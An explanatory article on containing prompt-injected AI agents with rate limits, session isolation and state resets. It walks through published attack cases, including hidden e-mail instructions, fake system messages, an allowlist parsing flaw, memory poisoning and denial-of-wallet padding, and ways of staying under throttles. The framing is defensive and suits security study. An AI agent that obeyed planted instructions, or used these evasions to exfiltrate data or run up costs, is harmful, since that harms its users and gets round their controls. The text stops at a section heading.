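# Rate limits, session isolation and state resets as ways to contain a compromised AI agent

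## What is a compromised agent, and what harm can it do?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it observes, chooses an action, has software carry the action out, and observes again. At each step of a browser agent's loop, the software around the model, called the host, sends the model the user's task and the current web page, either as text or as a screenshot. The model returns an instruction, such as to click the button marked "Continue". The host performs the click, and the next step begins with the resulting page. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) calls this a sense-plan-act loop. A chatbot only writes text, but an agent in such a loop can book a flight or clear an inbox while its user does something else.

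*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides an agent's tools into those that fetch information, such as a search or a file reader, and those that change something, such as a tool that sends e-mail or runs a command. Many agents also have a memory, which stores notes and gives them back to the model later. Some memories last for only one session (one continuous run of the agent on one task), while others carry over between sessions. According to the survey, each added freedom makes an agent more useful but also gives an attacker another way in.

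### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the most important attack on such agents. An attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or a flaw in anybody's code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model, gives the example of an e-mail containing a hidden instruction to send the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages.

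The weakness comes from how the host builds the model's input. The user's task and the page's content arrive in one stream of text, and the model can't reliably tell instructions from data. Mudryi and colleagues showed this on Browser Use, a popular open-source agent whose host placed the current page's text at the end of the input, where models tend to give it extra weight. They asked the agent to read the issues on a software project's page. One issue contained text disguised as a system message, which told the agent to visit another site and submit all the login details there. Browser Use gave the model placeholders instead of real passwords, but its host swapped the real values back in when it carried out an action. The attacker could therefore obtain a password that never appeared in the model's input.

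Planted text can look like help with the user's own task rather than an order. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) wrote injections of this kind, such as a note that the page is out of date and that a fuller version is available elsewhere. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, was less likely to raise a warning when they phrased the injection as a recommendation than when they phrased it as a command.

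An agent that follows such instructions is compromised and pursues the attacker's aims with its user's permissions. Websites recognise a logged-in visitor by cookies, small pieces of data that the browser sends with each request. The browser sends the same cookies whether the user or the agent clicks. The usual browser protections help little, because they are designed to stop hostile code on a page from running or from reaching into other sites. A prompt injection doesn't need hostile code, because the agent is a trusted program that can read the attacker's text and then do things the user could have done.

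Developers try to prevent attacks by training models to ignore planted instructions and by filtering what the model reads. Containment limits the harm if an attack succeeds. Three containment measures operate outside the model. A rate limit caps how many actions of some kind the agent may take in a given time. Session isolation keeps one session's data, logins and running programs out of reach of other sessions and of the user's own computer. A reset discards a session's state and starts again from a known clean state. A rollback is similar, but restores a state saved earlier.

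The host enforces these measures in ordinary code, so an attacker cannot remove them by persuading the agent, but the code can still contain mistakes. Browser Use let its operators restrict the agent to a list of approved domains. Mudryi and colleagues found that the check treated everything before the first colon in an address as the domain. An address with an approved domain in the user name field therefore passed the check, but the browser went to a different domain. The developers fixed this in the next version.

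### Where the agent runs and what it can reach

How much a compromised agent can do depends heavily on which browser it uses. Shapira and colleagues distinguish three deployments. An extension runs inside the browser the user has open, with all its logins. A local clean-browser agent starts a fresh browser on the user's computer, with no cookies or saved passwords, though it can log in to sites during the task. A remote isolated agent uses a browser on somebody else's server, and some remote agents keep the user's logins between sessions.

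They also list nine payloads, or actions an injection might make the agent take, and what each one requires. Based on those requirements, the last column below counts how many of the nine are possible in each deployment. It doesn't measure how often the attacks work.

| Deployment | What the agent can reach | Agent tested | Possible payloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension in the user's own browser | Open tabs, logged-in sites, saved passwords, camera and microphone permissions; local files if the user allows it | Do Browser | 9 of 9 |
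| Clean browser on the user's computer | Local files; sites it logs in to during the task | Browser Use | 8 of 9 |
| Remote browser that keeps logins | Accounts whose credentials the user has entered, now or earlier | OpenAI Operator | 7 of 9 |
| Remote browser that keeps nothing | The pages it visits | OpenOperator | 4 of 9 |

Only a browser extension can turn on the camera through a permission the user gave to a video-call site. Only an agent on the user's machine can steal local files. Taking personal data, hijacking credentials and acting in the user's name require a login. The other four payloads work everywhere: they make the agent abandon its task, trap it in an endless loop, send it to a page the attacker chose, or make it return false information to the user. False information can cost the user money if it leads them to buy the wrong thing.

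The agent in the bottom row has no logins, so it cannot read an inbox or pay an invoice. Once the user enters a password for such a task, many of the harms left out of the count become possible again, at least until the session ends.

### How often do attacks succeed?

In mid-2025, attacks on AI agents through web content succeeded most of the time. Shapira and colleagues built a harmless-looking travel site, posted malicious comments and images on it as any visitor could, and gave four agents ordinary tasks such as summarising a page. Do Browser joined the attacker's video call with camera and microphone on, sent saved Facebook credentials to the attacker's server, and posted a confession of theft on a Twitter test account. Browser Use uploaded a system file from the local disk. OpenOperator reloaded a page for several minutes until it crashed.

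For a more systematic comparison, the researchers ran Browser Use with different models, with 20 trials for each pairing of payload and model. Denial-of-service and phishing attacks succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials, and file theft and social media posts in 80 to 100%. These results assume an attacker who can revise the injections, since the researchers sometimes reworded the harder ones to suit a model. Operator, which asks for confirmation before many actions, was harder to manipulate. It posted an embarrassing comment without asking for confirmation only after the user had told it to handle the task "end-to-end".

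Those figures are now out of date. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still reported that a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical desktop without safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that its model withstood 99.79% of injection attempts, up from 96.23%, in an internal test with an automated attacker. That leaves about one success in 480 attempts. Anthropic published several tests of Claude Fable 5.1 the same month, and the results varied widely.

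| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Success per attempt without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tools and desktop, 37 scenarios | Fixed set of 1,804 attacks from public competitions | 0.1% | not reported |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Fixed attacks developed against an older model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Desktop, 14 scenarios | Program that refines its attacks on these scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
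| Coding, 40 scenarios | Stronger program, trained longer on these scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Anthropic considers the attacker in the last row unrealistically well placed, because it had practised on the same scenarios used in the test. All the successful attacks hit Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content blocks Fable 5.1. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. However, the combined figure is the relevant one for containment, because the product people use includes the handover. Handovers also account for 21 of the 29 successful attacks in the browser test.

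The browser row gives the most cause for optimism. The earlier Claude Opus 5 reached 0% across 129 browser scenarios, and according to The Decoder, Anthropic says the model is nearly immune to injection in the company's own software. If that held in general, there would be little left to contain. But the 0% depends on a product setting that scans incoming content and blocks dangerous actions. Without those safeguards, Opus 5 followed 2.09% of injections in the September test. The samples are also limited. When *n* independent trials produce no successful attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. For Fable 5.1's 1,100 attempts, that is 0.27%. But ten attempts at the same scenario are hardly independent, and counting the 110 scenarios instead gives 2.7%. Either bound holds only for attacks like those in the test, which nobody had tuned against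 the safeguards.

Low success rates still matter because sending an attack takes little effort. Anthropic notes that one e-mail can go to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, that e-mail would compromise about one agent on the first try. Some people also use less robust models. On the competition benchmark, attackers with fifteen attempts per scenario beat the best model from another developer 9.2% of the time, and most of the others between 24% and 53% of the time. *FrontierBreach*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, though PromptArmor has an interest in finding them.

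According to ITPro, OpenAI described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company has trained an automated attacker to search for injections that make a browser agent send e-mails or bank transfers. Anyone who runs an agent for long enough should probably plan for a successful attack.

### Four kinds of harm

At a hypothetical furniture maker with a dozen staff, the office manager has an agent that reads the shared inbox, answers suppliers, orders timber and pays invoices. It runs as an extension in the manager's browser, which is logged in to the firm's e-mail, its bank, two supplier shops and an accounting service. An e-mail that looks like an invoice arrives with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them.

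The agent might do the damage in a single act. For example, it could pay €18,000 into an account named in the hidden text, or copy a recovery code for the bank login into a reply. The payment is an external effect, a change made outside the agent's own system, and stopping the agent a second later does not undo it. A leaked secret is harder to reverse than a payment, which a bank can at least be asked to return. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) describes comparable demonstrations by the security company Zenity at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Zenity's researchers deleted a customer's rented cloud servers through Gemini in Chrome and stole every password in a user's password manager through Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

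Other harm builds up through repeated acts. The agent writes to all 900 of the firm's customers with a link to a false payment page, or buys gift cards at €40 each. Each act does limited damage, and the total depends on how many go through before somebody notices. Zenity's researchers made Anthropic's browser extension send phishing e-mails without the user's knowledge. An endless loop also causes cumulative harm, because every useless round adds to the computing bill. An attacker can sometimes choose between a single act and repeated ones, for example by taking the same €18,000 in one payment or as 450 gift cards.

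A compromise that persists into later sessions is harder to spot. Suppose the hidden text has the agent save a note in its memory saying that the timber supplier has changed banks. The session ends and nothing is missing. Three weeks later a genuine invoice arrives, the host loads the note into a new session, and the agent pays the attacker. The malicious e-mail may be long gone by then. Kim and colleagues list memory poisoning among the risks of giving an agent memory. The agent could also set up a rule that forwards incoming mail, or leave a calendar entry for itself to use later. At Black Hat, Zenity showed that a malicious site could create a false browsing history in all five AI browsers Zenity tested, by running quickly through a series of addresses. Persistence lengthens the exposure window, the time between a compromise and its end.

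The fourth kind of harm is spreading to other accounts or machines. The firm's inbox receives password-reset messages for its other services, so an agent that controls the inbox can take over the accounting service and then the supplier shops. A second login factor may not prevent this. SC Media reports that the compromised Anthropic extension got into protected accounts by waiting for one-time codes to arrive by e-mail. The agent can also send the hidden text to the firm's suppliers, whose own agents read their mail. It can also reach the computer the browser runs on. In one case, a malicious calendar invitation led to the takeover of a Comet user's PC in about five seconds, because Comet could read and write local files. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw.

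One attack can combine several of these. The agent at the furniture maker might leak a password in a single act, and the attacker might then use it to log in to the accounting service from a different computer, where no limit on the agent applies.

### The claim to test

Rate limits should reduce repeated acts, resets should end persistence, and isolation should limit spread, but none of these measures is well suited to stopping a single decisive act. Shapira and colleagues, who recommend rate limiting, concede that it may not prevent one high-impact action. Isolation helps only if it keeps the relevant login or secret out of the session, but the furniture maker's agent needs the bank login to do its job.

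Mudryi and colleagues are more confident, concluding that session isolation, throttling (their term for rate limiting) and automated state resets can minimise the impact of successful exploits. They assume that some attacks will get through any defence, which is sound given the rates above. If an agent is under suspicion, they advise wiping its memory, ending the session and starting afresh. If an agent suddenly downloads files, runs code and sends data out, they advise slowing or pausing it so that an administrator can step in.

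They did not measure any of this. They reviewed Browser Use's code and built a working attack on it, but ran no trial with a limit, an isolated session or a reset in place. The figures they cite on defences come from other researchers and concern prevention. For example, a detector cut successful attacks from about 25% to about 8% in one test environment.

The advice assumes that somebody notices the attack. A reset triggered by suspicion does nothing about an attack that nobody suspects, and Operator gave no warning of an injection when it posted its unwanted comment. Throttling gives an administrator more time to respond, but only if the administrator is watching. Mudryi and colleagues also treat resets and session isolation under one heading, although either can fail without the other. A well-isolated agent can run for a month on a poisoned memory, and an agent whose memory the host wipes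 every hour can still run in a browser that is logged in to the firm's bank account.

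## How does a rate limit bound the damage?

The usual way to enforce a rate limit is a token bucket. Each token is a permit for one action, unrelated to the text tokens that a language model processes. The bucket starts full, with B permits. The host removes one each time the agent acts and adds new ones at a steady rate r, up to a maximum of B. If the bucket is empty, the action waits or fails. In a time t, the agent can use the initial B permits and at most rt new ones, so it can take at most B + rt actions.

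Suppose the furniture maker's host limits e-mail with a reserve of B = 5 and a refill rate of r = 10 an hour. Hidden text takes over the agent at 10:00, and the manager notices at 10:30. In that half hour the agent can send at most 5 + 10 × 0.5 = 10 e-mails. Without a limit, it could send 600 at one every three seconds. On a normal morning, the reserve lets the agent answer a few waiting messages at once, while the refill rate limits how many it can send over the day. A counter that resets every hour gives a weaker guarantee, because with a limit of ten per clock hour the agent could send ten e-mails at 10:59 and ten more at 11:00.

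A rate limit slows an attack but doesn't end it, so the maximum damage grows until someone steps in. If nobody notices for a whole day, the agent can send 245 e-mails, and after just under 90 hours it could have written to all 900 customers.

The bucket also counts actions rather than harm. If no single action can cause a loss greater than m, the total loss is at most m(B + rt). Applying the e-mail limit's numbers to payments would not protect the firm's money, because a transfer of its whole balance uses only one permit. To bound m, the host needs a cap on value, such as a second bucket that holds up to €2,000 and refills at €1,000 a day. This would block the €18,000 payment, and an attacker who split the sum into €40 gift cards would get at most €3,000 on the first day. But it would also block a genuine €6,000 timber invoice unless the manager approved it.

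### What to count

The choice of what to count decides which attacks a limit affects.

| What the host limits | Harm it bounds | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Actions of one kind, such as e-mails | Repeated acts | One e-mail with 900 addressees |
| Recipients | Mass mailings | A message to one well-chosen person |
| Money | Payments and purchases | Harm without a price, such as a leaked password |
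| Steps per task | Endless loops and long detours | Attacks that take two or three steps |
| Text tokens or computing costs | The running bill | Damaging actions that need little computing |
| Data sent out | Theft of whole mailboxes or folders | A recovery code of a few characters |

A limit on recipients is usually better than a limit on messages. Under the ten-e-mail limit, a compromised agent could still reach all 900 customers by blind-copying them on one message.

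The more useful limits are harder to enforce on browser agents. An agent with an e-mail tool calls a function with a list of addresses, and the host can count them. A browser agent clicks a button, and the host has to work out from the page whether the click will send a message, pay an invoice or open a menu. Limits on clicks and steps are easy to apply, but the number of clicks or steps is only loosely related to the harm done.

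In January 2026 the most widely used toolkits for building agents mainly offered such simple limits. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, compared eight of them. All eight could cap the number of steps and set a time limit. Four fully supported rate limits and four partially supported them, but none had the kind of cost budget that Ye and Tan propose. Ye and Tan also describe a research system from late 2025 in which two of four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. This was an accident, but an attacker who plants an endless loop wants the same result. A budget of $50 a day would have limited the bill to about $550.

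Ye and Tan propose a "contract" that fixes an agent's input, required output, permitted tools, resources, time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. The resources might be 100,000 text tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5. The contract ends as soon as any one of these runs out. If the agent hands work to helper agents, their combined budgets may not exceed its own. Without this rule, a compromised agent could start ten helpers and get ten fresh budgets.

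### Before or after the action

A developer can tell the model how much of its budget is left and rely on it to stay within the limit. Ye and Tan call this soft enforcement and note that models often overrun a budget stated in their instructions, even without an attacker. An injection can also include an instruction to ignore the budget. Containment therefore requires hard enforcement, in which software outside the model tracks usage and halts the agent when the budget runs out.

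Hard enforcement can also let an agent exceed its budget, because the host gets a model call's text token count only after the call ends. The host can then refuse the next call, but it can't undo the one that went over. In one of Ye and Tan's 50 trials with research tasks, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. Capping the length of each response limits the overrun to one maximum-length response, or several if the agent makes calls in parallel.

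Going a few thousand tokens over the limit is tolerable, but checking a bank transfer after it has gone through only records the loss. The request itself contains the amount of a transfer, the recipients of an e-mail or the size of an upload, so the host can compare these with what is left in the bucket and refuse the request before anything leaves the system.

The limit can also be outside the host. The bank's daily transfer limit still applies when an attacker logs in from another computer with a stolen password. But the bank can't tell the agent's transfers from the manager's, so it will restrict both. A separate account for the agent, holding only enough money for the week's orders, would avoid this.

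When the agent reaches a limit, the host can delay the action, stop the agent or ask a person. Delay does the least harm to legitimate work, which merely finishes later, but it also lets a compromised agent continue. Stopping the agent ends the attack but interrupts its other work, so an attacker who wants to disrupt the firm can trigger the limit on purpose. Asking a person works if that person reads the request properly. A host that asks at the eleventh e-mail also doesn't rely on the model to decide whether to ask. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model may skip the question when an injection makes a harmful step look like a useful part of the task.

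These responses can also follow one another. Ye and Tan suggest a warning when the agent has used 80% of whichever resource is closest to running out. Mudryi and colleagues propose a "safe mode" for an agent that may be compromised, in which it can still read but any risky operation fails or goes to a person for review. However, a browser agent can leak a password just by reading, if it opens a page on the attacker's site with the password in the web address.

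### Limiting the attacker's attempts

A rate limit can also help before a compromise by giving the attacker fewer attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, this is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. While the chance is small, it is roughly p × n, so halving the number of attempts helps about as much as halving the success rate. Anthropic's improved safeguards reduced an automated attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. Over a few attempts, allowing the attacker about a sixth as many would have reduced the chance of a breach by a similar amount.

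Published tests with repeated attempts provide a check on the formula. The newest figures, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, are in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, gives figures for Opus 4.5, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Measured chance of a success | Chance by the formula |
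|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical desktop, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

Every measured figure is below the prediction, and for Opus 4.5 the gap widens with more attempts, probably because p varies between situations. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in a tenth of situations and never in the rest. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts success in 63% of situations after 100 attempts, but the attacker succeeds in only about 10%. VentureBeat's figures suggest that p can vary widely, since Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

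This is less reassuring for someone running a single agent. If that agent belongs to the vulnerable tenth, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 65%, although the published average would suggest 10%. The attempts may also not be independent. An attacker who sees how the agent reacted to one injection can improve the next, so p rises with each attempt, but repeating an identical injection may add very little to the chance of success.

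The number of attempts an attacker gets matters less for the best models than it used to. Schneier reports an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, which is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on a single attempt. The rate for Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 variant in the comparison, is 43.9% within 15 attempts, so a firm that chooses a cheaper model has more reason to limit attempts.

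Restricting an attacker's attempts is awkward in practice. A cap on outgoing e-mail doesn't limit how many malicious e-mails arrive. The host could let the agent read at most ten messages a day from unknown senders, but if each malicious message has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), an attacker who uses all ten slots every day would still have a 63% chance of succeeding by the tenth day. The limit only delays the breach unless the host also reacts to failed attempts, for example by blocking a sender after a filter finds an injection. An attacker could also fill the daily quota with junk, which would keep the agent from reading new customers' enquiries.

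### Virus throttling

Security researchers used rate limits to contain infected computers long before AI agents existed. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson noted that a computer infected with a fast-spreading virus tries to connect to as many other machines as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, often to machines it has contacted recently. His throttle therefore limits only connections to new machines. It reacts automatically because the fastest worms (viruses that spread by themselves over a network) can infect most vulnerable systems within minutes, before people can respond (Jung, Schechter and Berger, *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, 2004). Slowing the worm leaves time for a more careful response.

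*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a throttle built at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories. It keeps a list of five recently contacted machines and lets connections to them through at once. When the list is full, a connection to any other machine joins a queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue, along with any others to the same machine, and updates the list. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all new connections. Uninfected computers rarely had more than a handful of connections waiting.

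The time it takes to stop a worm depends on how fast the worm fills the queue. A worm that tries 20 new machines a second adds 20 connections to the queue while one leaves, so the queue grows by 19 a second and is full after about 5.3 seconds. Twycross and Williamson measured 5.44 seconds, and five connections got out in that time. They stopped Nimda, a real and much faster worm, in a quarter of a second, after a single connection.

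In another test, the Nimda worm infected all 16 computers on a network in just over 20 minutes when none had throttles. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it down. With throttles on three quarters, about half the machines were infected in the same time, and with throttles on all of them the worm could not spread. Staff at the laboratories did not complain about slow connections in initial trials, and in a simulation with recorded office traffic the throttle flagged none of it as a worm.

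Williamson later designed a similar throttle for e-mail, which would suit the furniture maker. The agent could answer its regular suppliers without delay, while messages to addresses the firm hasn't written to lately would wait in a queue. A phishing run to hundreds of such addresses would fill the queue within minutes, and the host could then stop the agent.

The results probably don't fully carry over to AI agents, because a worm has to reach many targets quickly, whereas an attacker who controls an agent may need only one new address to send a password to. Messages that pass the injection on to regular suppliers would not have to queue, since those addresses aren't new. A marketing agent that writes to new people all day would look like a worm.

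### Attacks that stay under the limit

An attacker can evade the throttle by staying within its rate. A worm that contacts one new machine a second never builds up a queue and can reach 86,400 machines a day. Similarly, a compromised agent that sends ten e-mails an hour, day and night, never exceeds the furniture maker's refill rate. The usual answer is a second limit over a longer period. With the hourly limit alone, 965 e-mails could go out in four days, but an additional cap of 30 a day would reduce that to 120. The slow pace also gives the manager more time to notice, though ten malicious e-mails an hour look much more like normal business than 600 in half an hour. The two caps also restrict the agent's legitimate e-mails on the busiest day of the year.

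An attacker can also get around a rate limit by spreading calls across many addresses or sessions. Mudryi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who pushes an agent service to 50,000 tool calls a minute from 1,000 internet addresses, each making only 50 calls and staying below its own limit. A compromised agent that can open new sessions may get a full allowance in each, and a counter stored inside a session is lost when the host restarts that session. The remedy is to count where the harm would occur. One counter for the firm's bank account covers every session that can pay from it, just as Ye and Tan's rule makes helper agents share one budget. However, one compromised session can then use up the allowance of all the others.

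The most serious objection to rate limits is still that a single action can be enough to do the damage. Where harm comes in amounts, the host can cap the value and require approval for larger payments. But some harm can't be usefully measured in amounts. Deleting the only copy of the order book takes one action, and a password is shorter than the greeting of an ordinary email, so a cap on outgoing data low enough to stop a password from leaking would stop all correspondence. In such cases the host has to withhold the ability or the secret itself from the agent.

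### Fitting the limit to the task

Fixed limits have to be generous enough for the agent's longest jobs, which leaves room for an attack during the short ones. Shapira and colleagues suggest setting a quota for each task instead. The agent estimates how much work to expect from the user's original instruction and receives a matching number of actions. For "summarise this webpage" the number would be small, so the agent would run out of actions if an injection sent it to post comments or visit unrelated sites. The estimate has to come before the agent opens the page, because the attacker's text could otherwise influence it.

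They also propose suppressing duplicates, such as repeated page reloads or identical form submissions. This would have stopped the loop in which OpenOperator reloaded a page until it crashed. As they acknowledge, an attacker can evade it with slight variations, and it also blocks legitimate retries. Their version instructs the agent to track its own recent actions, which is soft enforcement. A host that compares each action with the previous ones would be more dependable.

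Shapira and colleagues consider rate limits relevant to seven of their nine payloads and expect them to help most against endless loops. The two exceptions are payloads that make the agent abandon its task or return false information. This is plausible, because an agent that gives up early takes fewer actions than usual, and returning a false summary takes no more actions than returning a true one.

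For the six relevant payloads that aren't loops, their judgement looks optimistic. Most need only a few actions. To join the attacker's video call, for example, an agent opens an address and clicks a button or two. A quota of four actions for summarising a page might prevent that. But comparing flights on several sites can take dozens of actions, and a quota that large would also leave room for the call. Quotas therefore protect best on short, predictable tasks, where an agent saves its user the least work.

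Shapira and colleagues see the main drawback of strict limits as interference with exploratory and multi-step tasks, which can occur because nobody knows at the start how many actions an uncompromised agent will need. If the furniture maker's manager asks the agent to find a new oak supplier, the agent may need to visit five sites or fifty. Shapira and colleagues base these judgements on reasoning about how each attack works. They did not repeat any of their attacks on an agent with a rate limit, a task quota or duplicate suppression in place.

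## What happens to attacks and to legitimate work when agents are given budgets?

In two experiments from the autumn of 2026, researchers put budgets on AI agents and then attacked them. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested limits on the size, growth, number and cost of an agent's requests to its model. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a separate budget for each part of a task. Both groups used tool-calling agents, which send requests to other programs and read the replies, rather than browser agents.

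In both experiments the attacker only tries to waste the victim's money, so the results provide little evidence about theft or leaked passwords. They provide better evidence about how often a budget interrupts legitimate work, because that depends much less on what the attacker wants.

### Running up the bill

A denial-of-wallet attack makes the victim pay for useless computing. The name comes from cloud computing, where customers pay for what they use. Agents are vulnerable because the host usually resends the whole conversation with every call to the model, including the results of earlier tool calls, and the provider charges for all of it each time.

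Suppose the first request has P tokens and each tool result adds T tokens. The nth request then contains P + (n − 1)T tokens, and over N calls the model reads a total of

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

tokens. If P and T are both 1,000, ten calls add up to 55,000 tokens and twenty calls to 210,000. Twice as many calls cost almost four times as much. Honest tools have the same effect, but an attacker can pad the results and give the agent a reason to keep calling.

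In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the attacker controls a tool that the agent already has permission to use. In one example, the user asks for a report on a data breach, and the search tool returns 200 partial matches with a suggestion to continue on page 2. The attacker needs no password and doesn't have to change the agent's task, so a filter that looks for hijacking instructions may find nothing wrong.

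The researchers wrote six variants of the attack. The simplest padded each result with several hundred tokens. The others changed the format from one result to the next, sent the agent back and forth between tools, started with small results and enlarged them later, asked the model for long written answers, or increased the padding only while the agent kept making calls.

They ran 243 sessions, some attacked and some normal, on six model families including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In the worst session, the model read 14,293 times as many tokens as in its first request. That ratio exaggerates the damage, because the attacks started from a prompt of only 2 to 10 tokens, and one normal session reached 209. The costs are easier to interpret. Where list prices were available, the median attack cost $0.72 and the most expensive $3.40, while no normal session cost more than $0.025. These sums are small,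 but they could add up for a popular tool, which might serve thousands of sessions a day. In a more realistic setting, *Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026) used a malicious add-on to multiply the token use of OpenClaw agents by six or seven.

Most of the attacks' cost came from keeping the agent working. Under the simplest attack, Llama 3.3 ended every session within two turns, but the variant that started small kept it working and amplified its input about 17 times as much as the simplest attack did. Zhang and colleagues also compared sessions with exactly four tool calls each and found that attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as legitimate work, so a host can't recognise this kind of attack from the cost of a short session.

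### Shortening the conversation

Since the cost comes from resending old results, the host could delete them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks with models from two providers. They compared it with keeping everything and with replacing old results with short summaries, which the host wrote using fixed rules rather than a model.

When tasks needed facts from earlier results, agents whose histories were deleted succeeded on 2 of 12 tasks with each provider, while agents given summaries succeeded on 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. When each result repeated the earlier facts, keeping the full text cost 21 to 36% more than deleting or summarising it. Summaries are therefore a cheap defence if the host knows which facts to keep. Choosing those facts is probably easier for a timber price list than for an arbitrary web page. Summaries also don't limit how many more calls the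 agent makes.

### Four limits in the host

Zhang and colleagues therefore added four limits, which the host checks before it sends the next request to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed versions.

| Limit | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per turn and 50,000 per session |
| Growth from one request to the next | 10,000 tokens, or three times the size of the first request if the increase is above 2,000 tokens |
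| Tool calls | 5 turns in a row with tool calls, 3 calls per turn, 15 calls in total |
| Spending | $0.10 per session |

For example, if a session starts with a 1,000-token request, the growth limit stops the session as soon as one turn adds more than 3,000 tokens.

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against each of the three versions, and the limits stopped the attack in all 123 cases. The growth limit triggered first in 40 of the 41 attacks. Without the growth limit, the simplest attack cost $0.15 before another limit stopped it, compared with $0.02 with all four limits in place.

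A replay is an easy test because a recorded attacker cannot react to the defence. Zhang and colleagues also constructed seven sequences, most of them designed to evade the growth limit. The most expensive cost $0.105, slightly more than the $0.10 cap, because the host gets the price of a call only after making it. In live attacks, the limits stopped 23 of 25 sessions, and the provider's own size limit stopped the other two. In another live test, the host blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 legitimate tasks finish, though each task had only four steps.

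### How much legitimate work the limits stopped

The limits differed greatly in how they affected legitimate work. The table shows the results for the moderate settings and the alternatives that Zhang and colleagues tried.

| Limit | Legitimate work | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Growth limit | 1,050 short scenarios | 2 |
| Fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens on the prompt | Same 1,050 scenarios | 0 |
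| At most 5 tool turns in a row | 60 workflows of 8 to 12 steps | 60 |
| Turn limit that depends on growth, with the $0.10 cap | Same 60 workflows | 7 |
| Fixed $0.10 cap alone | 24 tasks with 10 milestones each | 9 |
| $0.10 cap that rises with verified progress | Same 24 tasks | 0 |

The growth limit made only two false interruptions in 1,050 runs, but the scenarios averaged about three turns, so this rate may not hold in longer sessions. Both interruptions occurred in sessions that started with a very small request, which made an ordinary tool result look like a large increase. Treating every first request as at least 768 tokens long removed both errors but let through slightly more of each attack.

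A plain cap on prompt size did as well on these scenarios and also stopped the six attacks in the comparison. However, it took an average of 4.7 turns to react instead of 2.3, and 26% of the attack got through before then rather than 5%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a huge bill might accept the slower reaction in exchange for a simpler rule.

The limit of five tool turns in a row failed because the workflows had at least eight steps, so the host stopped every one of them at the sixth turn. A fixed limit of 20 turns would probably have let most of them finish. But by the formula above, an attacker with 20 turns can make the model reread 19 times as much padding as an attacker with five.

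Zhang and colleagues instead made the turn limit depend on how much the conversation had grown. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, the $0.10 cap ended seven workflows early. They also designed the new rule using these same 60 workflows, so its result on them is not independent evidence that it works.

### Releasing money as the work progresses

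The spending cap had the same weakness as the fixed turn limit, since a long task can legitimately cost more than ten cents. Zhang and colleagues therefore raised the cap as the task progressed. The agent started with $0.10, and the host raised the total to $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten. The host checked each milestone against an answer fixed in advance, so neither the agent nor a tool could get more money just by reporting progress.

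On 24 new tasks, the agent succeeded on 22 with the rising cap and 13 with a fixed $0.10 cap. Both tests used the model Mistral Small 4, with the other limits switched off. The average session cost more with the rising cap ($0.113 compared with $0.099), but the cost per successful task was lower (about $0.12 compared with $0.18) because more tasks succeeded.

It's unclear how much of the gain came from checking progress, because the comparison didn't include a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have allowed just as many tasks to succeed. The advantage of checking is that an attack that keeps the agent busy without completing any milestones can use only the initial $0.10, but the comparison didn't include any attacks.

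Results under the fixed cap also varied with the order of the runs. The agent succeeded on 4 of 12 tasks when the capped run came first, but on 9 of 12 when it came second. Mistral charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has recently processed, so the second run of a task was probably cheaper. A discount can therefore determine whether a cap close to a task's normal cost interrupts the task.

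### Budgets based on ordinary runs

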